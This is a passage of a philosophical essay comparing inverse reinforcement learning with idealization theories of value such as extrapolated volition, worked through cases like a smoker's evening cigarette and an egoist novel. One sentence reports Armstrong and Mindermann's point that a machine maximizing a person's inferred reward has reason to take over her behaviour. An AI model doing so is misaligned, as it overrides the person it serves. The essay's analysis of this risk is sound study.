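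The order in which Mara learns things may also matter. Suppose full information includes both reading the novel and working for a year on a malaria ward, and whichever she does first stops the second from changing her. If she reads first, she ends up an egoist, and if she works first, she remains an altruist, even though she has read the same book and done the same work in both cases. She can also know that the opposite order would have led to the other outcome, so telling her about the effect need not remove it.

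The case is invented, and Carlsmith claims only that such dependence on order seems possible. Ordinary life gives this some support, since people's values often depend on whom they happened to meet and when. Skipping the process and imagining a Mara who already knows everything doesn't obviously help, because many different fully informed minds might count equally well as her.

It would help if we could exclude the novel as tampering. One test for tampering is whether an influence would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince Mara of anything, the fact that he convinced her of egoism counts for little. But people also grow attached to whatever family and home town they have, and we don't usually regard that as brainwashing. The test also fails to exclude the novel, which may convert people because of what it says.

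### Letting the person decide

Mara may have no settled view about whether the novel belongs in her idealization. She may believe in reading widely and also dread becoming an egoist. A subjectivist might simply let her decide, which is attractive and resembles the role CEV already gives people's own wishes. But telling her to resolve the conflict by her preferred method of reflection doesn't help, because the conflict is about which method to prefer.

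One could look at how Mara would design her own idealization, but her design might depend on the weather or on what she had for breakfast. Few people have an explicit plan for working out their values, though proponents sometimes write as if a person were already carrying one out and only needed more time to finish it. To find an implicit plan, somebody would have to decide which of Mara's possible designs express it and which are mistakes.

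It is also unclear why a person's attitudes about idealization should outrank her other attitudes. Carlsmith describes a woman, Harriet, who wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most of us would favor the wish, but both are desires, and the fact that one is about the other doesn't explain why it should take priority.

Mara's present attitudes about idealization would also become infallible, because they would determine the procedure used to judge everything else she wants but could not be judged themselves. The complaint in *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* would then apply again, this time to her views about how to reflect. People do revise those views. If a method of reflection led Mara to give up something she cherished, she might reasonably blame the method. And some people would choose badly by almost anyone's standards, for example by fixing their beliefs early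 and refusing to learn more.

We can't rule out such a procedure by saying that they wouldn't choose it if they were better informed and more reflective, because we need a procedure before we can know what their idealized attitudes are. We could avoid this circle by requiring only that a person who has been through a procedure approve of it, but this excludes very little. If Mara has read the novel, she approves of having read it, and if she has avoided it, she may well be glad of that too. Carlsmith points out that he could probably brainwash someone into caring only about paperclips and have the victim approve of the brainwashing, since it led to more paperclips.

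Adding more checks doesn't obviously solve the problem either. We might ask what Mara would want if ten copies of her thought for a thousand years and took no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking for just as long. But why not use a hundred copies, or have others check the checkers? An engineer could stop when further checking is no longer worth the effort, but a theory that defines what is valuable by the result needs some other reason to stop there.

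In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader proposed idealizing in small steps, each approved by the person who has taken the steps before it. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable process to defer to. It is better than self-endorsement because approval has to come beforehand, so if Mara dreads the novel, she can refuse it. But she can also refuse a good argument that she dreads, and a different first step might make her willing to accept the novel later. The reader conceded that even apparently simple steps involve value judgements, and expected that after the first obvious repairs, it would again be hard to decide which idealizations are best.

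### Choosing among ideal selves

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, accepts that a person has many ideal selves and tries to solve the problem anyway. The *rational underdetermination problem* arises when a person's reasons support many options about equally. Horne argues that idealization makes it worse for subjectivists, who some have thought largely escape it because desires seem to have strengths comparable on a single scale. Information removes some options, as when a man learns that his glass of gin is actually petrol, but it also adds others, such as a fruit he has never heard of but would love.

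Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, close relationships and, above all, to protect the environment. A fully informed Greenie might be a conservationist, a marine biologist or an investment banker in green technology. She might also be an eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and greatly enjoys the company of the people she works with. Believers in objective values can rule out the terrorist's life, but Horne thinks that subjectivists can't do so merely by requiring Greenie to be informed and coherent. If one ideal Greenie can appreciate all these lives, she may find them equally attractive. If no single ideal Greenie can appreciate them all, there are several ideal Greenies who disagree.

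A subjectivist could favour whichever ideal self preserves most of Greenie's present values. Horne asks whether to count those values by number, strength or duration, and argues that, however we count them, each fully informed and coherent version of Greenie is equally her. A subjectivist could also let the ideal selves vote. Horne expects that some suitable voting rule would usually produce a winner, but doubts that Greenie could find out the result or that it would motivate her if she did.

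Horne therefore gives the choice to the actual Greenie. She should do what one particular ideal self would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she were aware of them all. Horne compares this to appointing a trustee, who then acts in her interests instead of following her present wishes. Greenie is idealized because she is ignorant and inconsistent, but Horne argues that she can still make the final choice, because idealization has already removed the options that depend on those flaws and nothing prevents her from choosing freely among the rest.

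This solution keeps a person's good from becoming alien to her, which Loeb and Rosati both wanted. Horne acknowledges that it works only if she would make a definite choice. Mara might well appoint a different trustee at eleven in the evening than at breakfast. Horne also admits that no actual person could be aware of all her ideal selves. Somebody must therefore imagine a person who can survey them, and must decide how vividly and in what order she meets them. If the order affects whom she appoints, the choice among ideal selves depends on a setting that her actual psychology doesn't determine.

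### How much agreement is enough?

This shows only that Mara's idealized selves could differ. Perhaps every reasonable order of learning leads to much the same values, and the novel's effect wears off after enough further thought. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, although in the discussion of his essay he guessed that the results would be fairly sensitive to where a person starts. We have no direct evidence, because nobody has carried out an idealization of this kind. Convergence might also be less reassuring than it sounds, since every version of Mara could become fixated on the same idea on her way to full information. If the result defines her values, it is hard to explain how that would be a mistake.

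Another reply is that most useful concepts are vague. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person may have. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfectly precise procedure, but it helps most in clear cases, and a machine asked what to do with Mara's $10,000 may face an unclear one.

Partial agreement seems more useful. Few if any plausible idealizations of Mara would want to spend her life eating bricks or maximizing the helium in the universe. If they all reject those plans, adopting them would be a mistake, even though the idealizations disagree about much else. They might also all prefer a future designed by any one of them to the one she would create without further reflection. A machine that acted only where they agreed could avoid some disasters. It would still have no guidance about the $10,000, because the Mara who has read the novel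 and the Mara who hasn't disagree about it.

Someone might argue that Mara should assume reasonable procedures converge. If they do, she gains by following them, and if they don't, she loses nothing because every outcome is equally good. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this holds only for people whose values are still unsettled. Mara already cares about helping others, so she loses something by her own values if an arbitrary procedure turns her into an egoist.

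Carlsmith concludes that Mara can treat her idealized selves as advisers and decide how far to defer to each. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow it. But if Mara may reject any idealized self she dislikes, she needs some other way to tell a wise rejection from a stubborn one. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out account of how such choices avoid being arbitrary.

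## Can each problem be rewritten as the other?

Mara could use a good model of her mistakes to decide which of her idealized selves to trust, and an observer could identify those mistakes by consulting an idealized self that was trustworthy. Each problem therefore seems to need a solution to the other. We can translate each problem into the other using planners and reward functions, though one direction of the translation proves much less than it seems to. Except where a source is credited, the translation is original reasoning, not a published result.

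### From a planner to an idealized person

A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* summed up the aim of IRL in terms that Armstrong accepted. A machine should learn a person's values and then pursue them with a perfect planner, since the person's own planner often misses the best action. If p is the planner we assume for Mara and p\* is the perfect one, the steps are

$$\pi \;\longrightarrow\; R \ \text{ with } \ p(R)=\pi \;\longrightarrow\; p^{*}(R)$$

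The result is another policy, that of someone who has the values we inferred for Mara and none of the limitations we attributed to her. That is a fair description of an idealized person, so anyone who assumes a planner and then replaces it has chosen an idealization too, even if they don't think of it that way.

Under the planners that IRL usually assumes, idealizing a person changes their choices only modestly. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most IRL algorithms assume optimality, Boltzmann rationality or causal entropy maximization. If Mara already plans optimally, a perfect planner can't improve on what she does. The result is what Yudkowsky calls "ground zero", the person's actual decision with no extrapolation. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the idealized Mara always does what the actual Mara does most often, so she watches another episode every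 night.

Unlike idealization theories, the planner assumption lets us hold R fixed while improving p, much as an engineer could upgrade a robot without changing its goal.

But the perfect planner has settings too. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) describes simulations in which a machine interacts with a simulated person whose discounting it doesn't know. The person gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + γt), so with γ = 2 a reward one step away counts for a third of an immediate one. The machine discounts by a constant factor of 0.95 per step. When γ is 0.5 or less, the person takes the route that the machine's objective favours, and when γ is 2.0 or more, the person can behave inconsistently over time. The machine's discount factor works as an idealization parameter, and nothing about the simulated person makes 0.95 the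 right value.

The translation also leaves open whether to ask what the improved person would do or what she would recommend to the actual person, and the same reward function can lead to different answers. A Mara with perfect self-control could keep a television in her bedroom because she would switch it off at eleven, but she might advise the actual Mara to move it out.

A third possibility is to turn the actual Mara into the ideal one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine trying to maximize an imperfect person's reward function has a reason to take over her behaviour, if only to make her pursue that reward function rationally. They acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity. In extrapolation proposals, the improved person is only hypothetical, and CEV would also involve finding out whether Mara wants anyone to improve her.

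### From idealized values back to a planner

Now suppose an idealization operator has given us Mara's idealized values, which might include eight hours of sleep a night and a job restoring old boats. By Theorem 1, some planner turns these values into her actual policy, so we can always describe her life as a flawed pursuit of the life she would want if idealized.

This step is easy because the planner's output need not depend on the values it receives. The step would work equally well if the operator had returned a stranger's values. Calling Mara's office job an error then means only that it differs from the operator's recommendation. A useful planner would explain the difference, for instance by modeling Mara as unaware of boat restoration or unable to plan past the first year's loss of income.

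A substantive equivalence would therefore have to hold between reasonable planners and reasonable idealizations. Any planner we would accept as an account of Mara's flaws should lead to an idealization we would accept as an improvement, and vice versa. A reasonable decomposition is one that fits human judgements about rationality, and a reasonable idealization could similarly be one that people would recognize as an improvement. Neither definition is formal enough to support a proof, so we can only look at cases.

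One formal obstacle remains, because a planner is a function and so produces only one policy from each reward function. Suppose Mara and Tom behave differently today but would have the same values after enough reflection. No single planner can turn those shared values into both of their policies. We can give them different planners, which seems sensible since people have different biases. But an observer who applies one planner to everybody assumes that people who would behave differently in the same circumstances value different things. That assumption conflicts with the hope that people's extrapolated wishes will converge.

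### Improvements that are already in the policy

Christiano imagines a lookup table that records a person's response to every sequence of observations. Such a table already contains much of what extrapolation proposals require. Mara's table has a row for eleven o'clock on an ordinary Tuesday, another for the same hour after she has read a good book about sleep, and another for after a quiet week spent thinking. It has separate rows for reading the egoist novel before her year on the malaria ward and for reading it afterward, in case the order matters. It also lists what she would say in each case if someone asked her what she wanted.

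Facts, arguments, experiences and time to think are all inputs to Mara's policy, so somebody who knew her complete policy would know the outcome of every idealization that consists only of inputs. They would still have to decide which outcome to trust. Setting the parameters for facts, order and duration means choosing which rows of the policy override the others. For example, if we let the Mara who has read the book about sleep overrule the one who hasn't, we are assuming that her planner works better after she reads the book. For idealizations that consist only of inputs, choosing the idealization is the same decision as choosing where the planner errs.

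The choice of row is sometimes easy. Yudkowsky's Fred asks for box A but would ask for box B if he could look inside both, and the second request is clearly the one to honour. The choice is harder when Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who must specify the code of a safe AI. A crash course might prepare him, but it would take years, and different possible versions of Fred would probably write different AIs. Fred's table includes all those versions, and none is obviously entitled to decide for the Fred who has never heard of computers.

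Engineers already choose rows on a small scale. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to talk with users and help them work out how an AI agent should act, on the grounds that people rarely have ready-made preferences about new situations and form them by reflecting. This is plausible, but the design still lets the answer after the conversation override the answer before it, and different prompts would have led to a different row.

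The table also includes rows that nobody should trust. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a complete policy covers what a person does after manipulative advertising, propaganda, drugs or coercive brain surgery. They say that a machine *overrides* someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by the standard of that function. This could serve as the test for tampering that the case of the novel lacked, but only after we have chosen Mara's reward function, and two that fit her policy give different answers. If her reward function is altruistic throughout, the novel overrides it, because afterwards she keeps the $10,000. If it favours giving the money away before she reads the novel and keeping it afterwards, she is rational all along and the novel overrides nothing.

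The same definition has no natural zero, because a machine that could make Mara more rational but leaves her as she is also counts as overriding her. People ordinarily distinguish clearly between failing to lend someone a useful book and brainwashing her, but the definition doesn't capture that difference.

The table can also represent only a limited amount of idealization. Mara could read for forty years, but she would die before receiving a thousand years' worth of observations, so every row would then record only that she is dead. No human being could receive full information about every life she might lead, so idealizing Mara that far requires changing her in some way other than giving her more observations.

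### Improvements that rebuild the person

Yudkowsky's phrase "thought faster" covers both an extra week of thinking and a brain with more neurons, but only the extra week corresponds to a sequence of observations. Greater self-control, a better memory and faster thought would change how Mara responds to inputs, but her policy describes only how she responds now.

Two chess programs can have the same policy, making the same move in every position, even if one searches three moves ahead and the other looks up the moves the first would make. Extending the search to six moves would improve the first program but not the second, which has no search to extend. A program's policy therefore can't determine what effect searching further ahead would have.

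Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the agent helps. Alice holds a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he might have a better one. She calls. In one version, she wants the money and calls because she estimates from the cards that she will probably win. In another, she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, judges from his manner that he has the better hand, and calls so that he can take her money. If we improved her ability to estimate who will win, the Alice who wants money would still call, but the one who wants to flatter Bob would see that she would probably beat him, and fold. The two Alices would also behave differently over many hands, so unlike the chess programs, they don't share a complete policy. The example still shows that a rebuilding idealization needs to know how the decision came about. As Armstrong and Mindermann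 note, it also works only if the parts of Alice's algorithm do what their labels suggest, and the parts of a human brain aren't labeled.

This gives planner models an advantage. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person by her utilities, her beliefs, a constant k for how steeply she discounts the future, a constant for how noisily she chooses, and whether she foresees her own changes of mind. With such a model of Mara, "Mara with more self-control" has an exact meaning. We set k to zero, keep her utilities and compute what she would do.

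This may not describe a real Mara with more self-control. A drug that made her more patient might also make television duller for her, and then changing k alone would describe nobody who could exist. If we count surgery as one more situation she might face, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, the policy gains a row for every possible operation. But those rows don't determine which of the resulting people is Mara with more self-control and which is somebody else with her memories. Whoever wrote the model settled that by definition when they decided what belongs in k and what belongs in the utilities.

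### The evening cigarette

Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Suppose that this is Mara. An evening cigarette gives her 10 units of pleasure at once and costs her 15 units of ill health later. She gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. Laibson (2018) uses the same weight to illustrate *present bias*, with the formula

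$$U_t = u_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(u_{t+1} + u_{t+2} + u_{t+3} + \dots\right)$$

where the u's are the amounts of utility she receives at each time. In the evening the cigarette is worth 10 − 7.5 = +2.5 to her, so she smokes it. In the morning the pleasure and the harm both lie ahead, so the same cigarette is worth 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −2.5. She therefore pays up to 2.5 units for somebody to take her cigarettes away.

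Reading A treats the evening as the mistake. The harm really counts for 15 units to her, but in the evening her planner gives it only half its weight. The cigarette's true value is 10 − 15 = −5. Reading B treats the morning as the mistake. The harm really counts for 7.5 units to her, and in the morning she gives only half its weight to a pleasure she isn't yet craving. The true value is then 10 − 7.5 = +2.5.

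| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| What the pleasure is worth to her | 10 | 10 |
| What the harm is worth to her | −15 | −7.5 |
| Her planner's error | Halves whatever lies in the future | Halves a pleasure she isn't craving yet |
| Her evaluation in the evening | 10 − 7.5 = +2.5 | 10 − 7.5 = +2.5 |
| Her evaluation in the morning | 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 | 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 |
| True value of the cigarette | −5 | +2.5 |

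The two readings match on both choices and on every number that goes into them, but differ on whether someone who takes Mara's cigarettes away is helping her. Waiting for the harm to arrive may not show which reading is right. If Mara would then give up 15 units to be rid of her cough, Reading A explains this directly, while Reading B needs the added assumption that she exaggerates a discomfort while she is suffering it. That makes Reading B more complicated, but people in discomfort may well exaggerate, and simplicity is a poor guide to values anyway.

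Reading A roughly corresponds to an idealization that consults Mara when she is calm and no cigarette is within reach, as in the morning. She would then want the cigarettes removed, but would pay only half of the 5 units that their removal is worth to her under Reading A, so she would refuse to pay 3. Even when calm, she discounts future benefits against money she has to pay now.

Reading B corresponds to vivid acquaintance. Someone who wants Mara to judge the cigarette with full imaginative knowledge of what it is like would say that, in the morning, Mara has forgotten the craving. There is some evidence of this kind of forgetting. *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* assigned 98 smokers to three conditions. One group predicted their responses to a later craving while they were craving a cigarette, another made the prediction while they were not, and a comparison group experienced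 a high-craving session. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* summarizes the study as finding that smokers who weren't craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one when they later were.

Craving also distorts predictions. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* cites a finding that smokers who are craving a cigarette overestimate how much they will want one in the future. This gives Reading A some support, although a false forecast of tomorrow's craving doesn't show that smoking tonight is a mistake. The research shows that both states produce errors of fact, but it doesn't settle how much the craving should count. Even if Mara predicted her evening craving perfectly at breakfast, she could still want the cigarettes gone.

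"Vivid acquaintance" also depends on what she pictures. Suppose that imagining something vividly restores its full weight, and that the harm is 15 units before discounting. If Mara vividly imagines the pleasure at breakfast, the cigarette is worth 10 − 7.5 = +2.5. If she imagines the harm instead, it is worth 5 − 15 = −10, and if she imagines both, it is worth −5. So vividness leads to Reading B only if she imagines the pleasure alone. Psychologists vary what smokers imagine. Ruhi-Williams, King and colleagues (2022) explain in *Episodic Future Thinking about Smoking-Related Illness* that earlier experiments usually had people imagine pleasant future events, which reduced both their discounting and their smoking in the laboratory. They set out to test imagined illness.

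Most models of temptation exclude Reading B before they are fitted to any data. Evans and colleagues consider a woman who sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Their model allows her to be a *naive* planner, who doesn't foresee the temptation, or a *sophisticated* one, who foresees it and may take a longer route to avoid it. Mara is sophisticated when she pays to have her cigarettes removed. In one test, an agent chose doughnuts two times out of three, and the model still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. But the model measures preference by utility before discounting, which excludes the possibility that the plan to eat at the café was itself the error.

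In a related experiment, 120 people judged explanations of such routes after seeing earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that Reading A comes naturally to people in such a case, which makes it reasonable in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It doesn't show that the judges would say the same about a woman who plans each morning to skip dinner and is glad every evening that she didn't.

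Laibson's slides include a case where the intuition is weaker. Effort e on a task brings an immediate disutility of e²/2 and a later benefit of e. From a distance, a person with the weights above plans an effort of 1, but when the time comes she makes an effort of only ½. The mathematics is the same whether the task is exercise or unpaid overtime, but most people would probably blame laziness if it is exercise, and might say that the plan was too ambitious if it is overtime.

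Governments face the same choice when they regulate. In Rasmusen's (2012) simplified economic model, a smoking ban raises the welfare of people with present-biased preferences, given a particular social welfare function. On Reading B, banning Mara's evening cigarette would leave her 2.5 units worse off each time.

### Which parameters have a counterpart?

The cigarette involves only one kind of flaw. The table below sets out how well other idealization parameters correspond to assumptions about a planner.

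| Idealization parameter | Planner assumption | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | False or missing beliefs | When information changes what she wants for its own sake |
| Longer thought | Limited planning depth | When thinking leads her to revise her goals |
| The wished-for self | Weak self-control | When she wishes to have different goals |
| Order of learning | Usually none | An ideal Bayesian reaches the same beliefs in either order |
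| Growing up together | None in the single-agent case | Other people also change in response to her |

The two problems match most closely on knowledge. If we correct Fred's belief about the boxes and keep his desire for the diamond, we get the same answer as Yudkowsky does by extrapolation. Evans and colleagues infer beliefs and preferences together, and find that different combinations can explain the same behavior. Someone who takes a longer route around the doughnut shop may be avoiding temptation, or she may prefer a noodle shop and not know it is closed. The observer can know that the shop is closed without knowing what she believes about it, so even here the observer needs assumptions about her.

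The novel doesn't fit this pattern, because it contains no falsehoods and corrects none. It changes what Mara wants, whereas a better-informed planner with the same reward function would only change how she pursues it. Similarly, a planner that thinks longer finds the simple way to reach the banana in Yudkowsky's example of the ropes and sticks, but the value it assigns to the banana stays the same.

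The self a person wishes to be can differ from their actual self in its planner or in its reward function. If Mara wishes she could stick to her bedtime, we can treat her weakness as a flaw in the planner and repair it. If she wishes she cared more about strangers, repairing her planner won't help, because a perfect planner pursues whatever reward function it receives. Yudkowsky doesn't draw this distinction. He suggests that if people routinely modified themselves, we would regard Fred's predictable regret at wanting to kill Steve as much like his regret at choosing the wrong box. We can treat Fred's hatred as a planner flaw too, by calling it a bias and saying that his reward function never favoured the killing. But then the repair is justified by the observer's decision to assign hatred to the planner, rather than by Fred's wish to be free of it. The observer would have made the same decision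 if Fred were proud of his hatred.

Growing up together has no counterpart in a planner for one person, since living in isolation isn't an error of reasoning. It has a partial counterpart in the policy, because what Mara's friends say to her is an input. Her policy gives her reply to every remark, but her friends' next remarks depend on that reply and on their own policies. Extrapolating her in company therefore requires all of these policies and a decision about which people to include.

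### Degenerate idealizations

The degenerate decompositions from the discussion of simplicity have counterparts among idealizations. The greedy planner, on which Mara wants to do exactly what she does, corresponds to no idealization. The indifferent planner with its empty reward function corresponds to an idealized self that values nothing, perhaps because she has come to see all her desires as baseless. Negating a planner and its reward function corresponds to an idealized self whose values are the opposite of what we took Mara's to be. All three are easy to specify, and Mara's behaviour rules out none of them. Idealizations are even less constrained than decompositions, because a planner and reward function must reproduce what Mara does, while an idealized self doesn't have to predict any behaviour.

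Using no idealization is less absurd than its counterpart, assuming that Mara never makes a mistake. Few people believe that assumption, but many believe that others should treat her as if her decisions were final. Yudkowsky himself holds that a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. He thinks different precautions apply to a machine.

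In a more extreme example, Yudkowsky notes that one could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves. He answers that "Fred would object". This suggests requiring that the person accept the idealization, and one commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggested something similar for reward functions. Unlike an agent that only presses buttons, a human can consider a proposed account of her values and approve or disapprove of it.

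But Fred's objection is also behaviour. His policy includes objecting when someone describes the potted plant to him, so every decomposition of the policy reproduces the objection. On the negated account of Fred, he objects to the idealizations that would serve him best. On the indifferent account, his objection expresses no preference. The objection counts against the plant only if we make an assumption about his planner, that what Fred says about his own idealization roughly reflects what he values.

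This assumption is modest, and rejecting it would make it hard to learn anything from anyone. Armstrong adopts a version of it in *Reward learning summary*, using people's opinions about their own values and rationality as normative assumptions that help a machine find better decompositions. He adds that people's values would still be underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann give one reason, citing research in which people's judgements about their own values varied with the order of the questions. If Mara's approval depends on what the interviewer asked beforehand, someone has to decide which questions to ask and in what order.

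Somebody also has to choose when to ask whether the person endorses the idealization. Asking only afterwards excludes very little, since many processes leave people glad to have gone through them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a formal measure of endorsement that uses a person's preferences at a chosen final time T to test whether she would rather that some readily available part of the interaction had gone differently. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on T and mentions alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a period. Anyone who uses the measure must also specify how to elicit or infer the person's judgement and which parts of the interaction count as revisable.

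Suppose a machine leaves Mara's cigarettes where they are. If T falls that evening, she endorses what it did, and if T falls the next morning, she wishes it had thrown them away. Assuming that she answers sincerely rules out the potted plant and the inverted self, but it rules out neither Reading A nor Reading B, because she is sincere both times.

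## Do the two problems share one underdetermination?

Mara smokes in the evening and pays in the morning to have her cigarettes taken away. An observer may never learn which of these is her mistake, either because nobody can find the answer or because there isn't one. The comparison between IRL and extrapolation depends on this difference, because both could leave the same answers open for different reasons.

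### Missing evidence and missing facts

Historians will never find out whether Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday, but he either did or he didn't. This is an example of *underdetermination*, where the evidence is compatible with several answers and one of them may still be correct. The same question about Hamlet is an example of *indeterminacy*, where no fact makes either answer correct, because Shakespeare wrote nothing about it and there is no Hamlet outside the play.

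The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translation is indeterminate. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The word may mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Pointing doesn't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but asking requires translating "same", and a suitably odd translation of "same" makes the answer fit the odd translation of "gavagai". Two complete translation manuals could therefore fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree. In much the same way, an observer who attributes a strange reward function to Mara can make it fit her behavior by also attributing a strange planner to her.

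Quine held that meaning involves nothing beyond what people are disposed to do, and so that there is no further fact for a translation manual to be right about. He thought there were such facts for theories in physics, even though those theories also go beyond the evidence. Noam Chomsky replied that linguistics is in the same position as every other science. They disagreed about whether anything lies behind the behaviour, and inventing more manuals can't settle that.

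Theorem 1 leaves the same question open. It implies indeterminacy only if we also assume that nothing besides Mara's policy could make a reward function hers. Armstrong and Mindermann don't assume this, and they write of "the true decomposition" as if there were one. But *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, which relies on the same result, holds that whether an agent has certain preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that someone chooses for a purpose.

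With extrapolation, the gap looks like indeterminacy from the start. If we knew how every possible idealization of Mara would turn out, and two reasonable ones gave different answers about her $10,000, we would have no more evidence to gather. If her values are by definition whatever the right idealization produces, and nothing makes either idealization the right one, there is no fact about what she values in this case.

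### Charity as a rationality assumption

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. He asked how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants, and what his words mean, rather than how anyone would find this out. He proposed constraints that any set of answers should satisfy. One, the *rationalization principle*, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. Another, the *principle of charity*, is that Karl should, as far as possible, have the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led. These are roughly the ones we would have formed in his place, so Karl may be wrong where his history would have misled us too.

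Donald Davidson gave charity an even larger role. An interpreter who knows neither what a speaker means nor what he believes can't work out one without the other. Davidson's interpreter therefore starts by assuming that the speaker is right about most things by the interpreter's own standards, for example about whether it is raining. Davidson thought we had no choice about this, because if our interpretation made somebody wrong about nearly everything, we would have no reason to think we had understood him.

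These principles restrict the planner before anyone infers values, so they work as rationality assumptions. Applying Lewis's two constraints to the degenerate decompositions shows what each contributes. The rationalization principle excludes the indifferent planner, because a Mara who wants nothing has no reason to act. It also excludes the anti-greedy planner, who always picks what she hates most. But it allows the greedy planner, because all of Mara's actions make sense if she values doing exactly what she does. Excluding that planner requires the principle of charity, under which nobody with Mara's history ought to have such a peculiar desire. Charity therefore restricts the reward function as well as the planner, and the interpreter has to judge what someone with Mara's history ought to want.

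Charity doesn't settle how to interpret the evening cigarette, because Reading A makes Mara unreasonable in the evening and Reading B makes her unreasonable in the morning. Lewis held as a credo that if somebody proved that two very different interpretations perfectly satisfied all the known constraints, this would only prove that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. But he accepted that a person's attitudes could be indeterminate when no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises fit about equally well. Mara seems to be such a case. If so, the inconsistency that makes her values hard to infer may also leave some of them indeterminate.

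In everyday life, charity rarely feels like an assumption. *Humans interpreting humans* gives some deliberately obvious examples. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry, and someone drunk is less rational about carrying out plans. The assumption about drunkenness lets us decide which Mara to trust, but we couldn't establish it by watching drunk people unless we already had some idea of what they were trying to do.

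*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* attributes this agreement to our evolved empathy. People once explained thunder by saying that Thor was angry. That explanation is far more complex than electromagnetism, but it comes easily to us because we already understand anger. A machine without human empathy could predict us perfectly and still conclude that we are fully rational, and the post says "it would not be wrong".

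Charity is also much less definite than the assumptions used in IRL, such as Boltzmann rationality, which has one constant to set. A response to Armstrong's later research agenda, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, describes the intentional stance as a family of strategies for learning about people, modelling them and interacting with them. Charity could be described the same way, since neither Lewis nor Davidson supplied rules that a programmer could implement directly.

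### The case for one problem

Carlsmith describes Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays to swap her tickets around this circle. Anyone who wants to rank the cities has to discard one of these preferences. New York comes first if they discard the preference for Los Angeles over New York, San Francisco if they discard New York over San Francisco, and Los Angeles if they discard San Francisco over Los Angeles.

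An IRL observer has to decide which of three comparisons Francene's planner gets wrong, and anyone who idealizes her has to decide which of the same three preferences to remove. The fact that her preferences are circular gives neither of them a reason to choose one over the others. Carlsmith supposes that Francene would put New York first if she thought about how much money she was losing. That would settle the question only if we trusted her judgment on reflection over her judgment when buying tickets.

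Carlsmith lists eight cases that make idealization attractive, but counts only one as a straightforward mistake about how to get what one wants. In that case, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really an unconscious robot. Both methods would correct his false belief, as they would with Fred and the boxes. In another case, Ernesto is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand, which he really doesn't want to do. An idealizer would say that he would want to do it if he reflected dispassionately, and an IRL researcher might say that fear is interfering with his planning. Most of us would agree with both, but both assume that Ernesto judges better when he is calm. Carlsmith asks why calm judgments should count for more than heated ones, and what an evaluative bias could be if there is no independent truth about value.

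The same problem affects the idea that Mara might already be following a plan to work out her values. Carlsmith calls it "a very substantive interpretative step" to treat her possible choices as parts of such a plan rather than as noise or mistakes. An observer using IRL takes the same step when interpreting Mara's bedtime.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the gap between *is* and *ought*. David Hume complained that moralists move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. In the IRL version, the gap is between behaviour (what is) and the reward function (what ought to be).

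This comparison is only partly right. Mara's desire for rest seems to be a fact about her psychology. Carlsmith's Harriet wants her colleague to suffer, and nobody concludes that anyone ought to make him suffer. Hume's gap lies between what Harriet wants and what anyone should do about it, while the theorem concerns the earlier step of inferring what she wants from what she does. That inference involves an "ought" because the observer sorts her choices into successes and errors, and an error is a choice she ought not to have made, given her aims. But if we could learn her aims in some other way, we could identify her errors by comparing her choices with those aims, without a prior standard of error.

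In the discussion of *Some Comments*, its author gives a broader argument for treating the problems together. He or she imagines training a program to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary, and then asking it for 33. The examples alone don't determine the answer, so it has to depend on the program's design or on further information. Similarly, people whose values agree in every ordinary case may disagree about a utopia. One critic replied that travellers learn the values of foreigners reasonably well if they make an honest effort. The author answered that travellers can talk to people and learn which concepts they use, whereas many proposed systems would see only a sample of behaviour.

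But all learning needs assumptions, so this doesn't show that inference and extrapolation have any special connection. Francene's tickets are better evidence of one, because in that case both methods need the same assumption to choose among the same answers.

### A robot whose goal we can read

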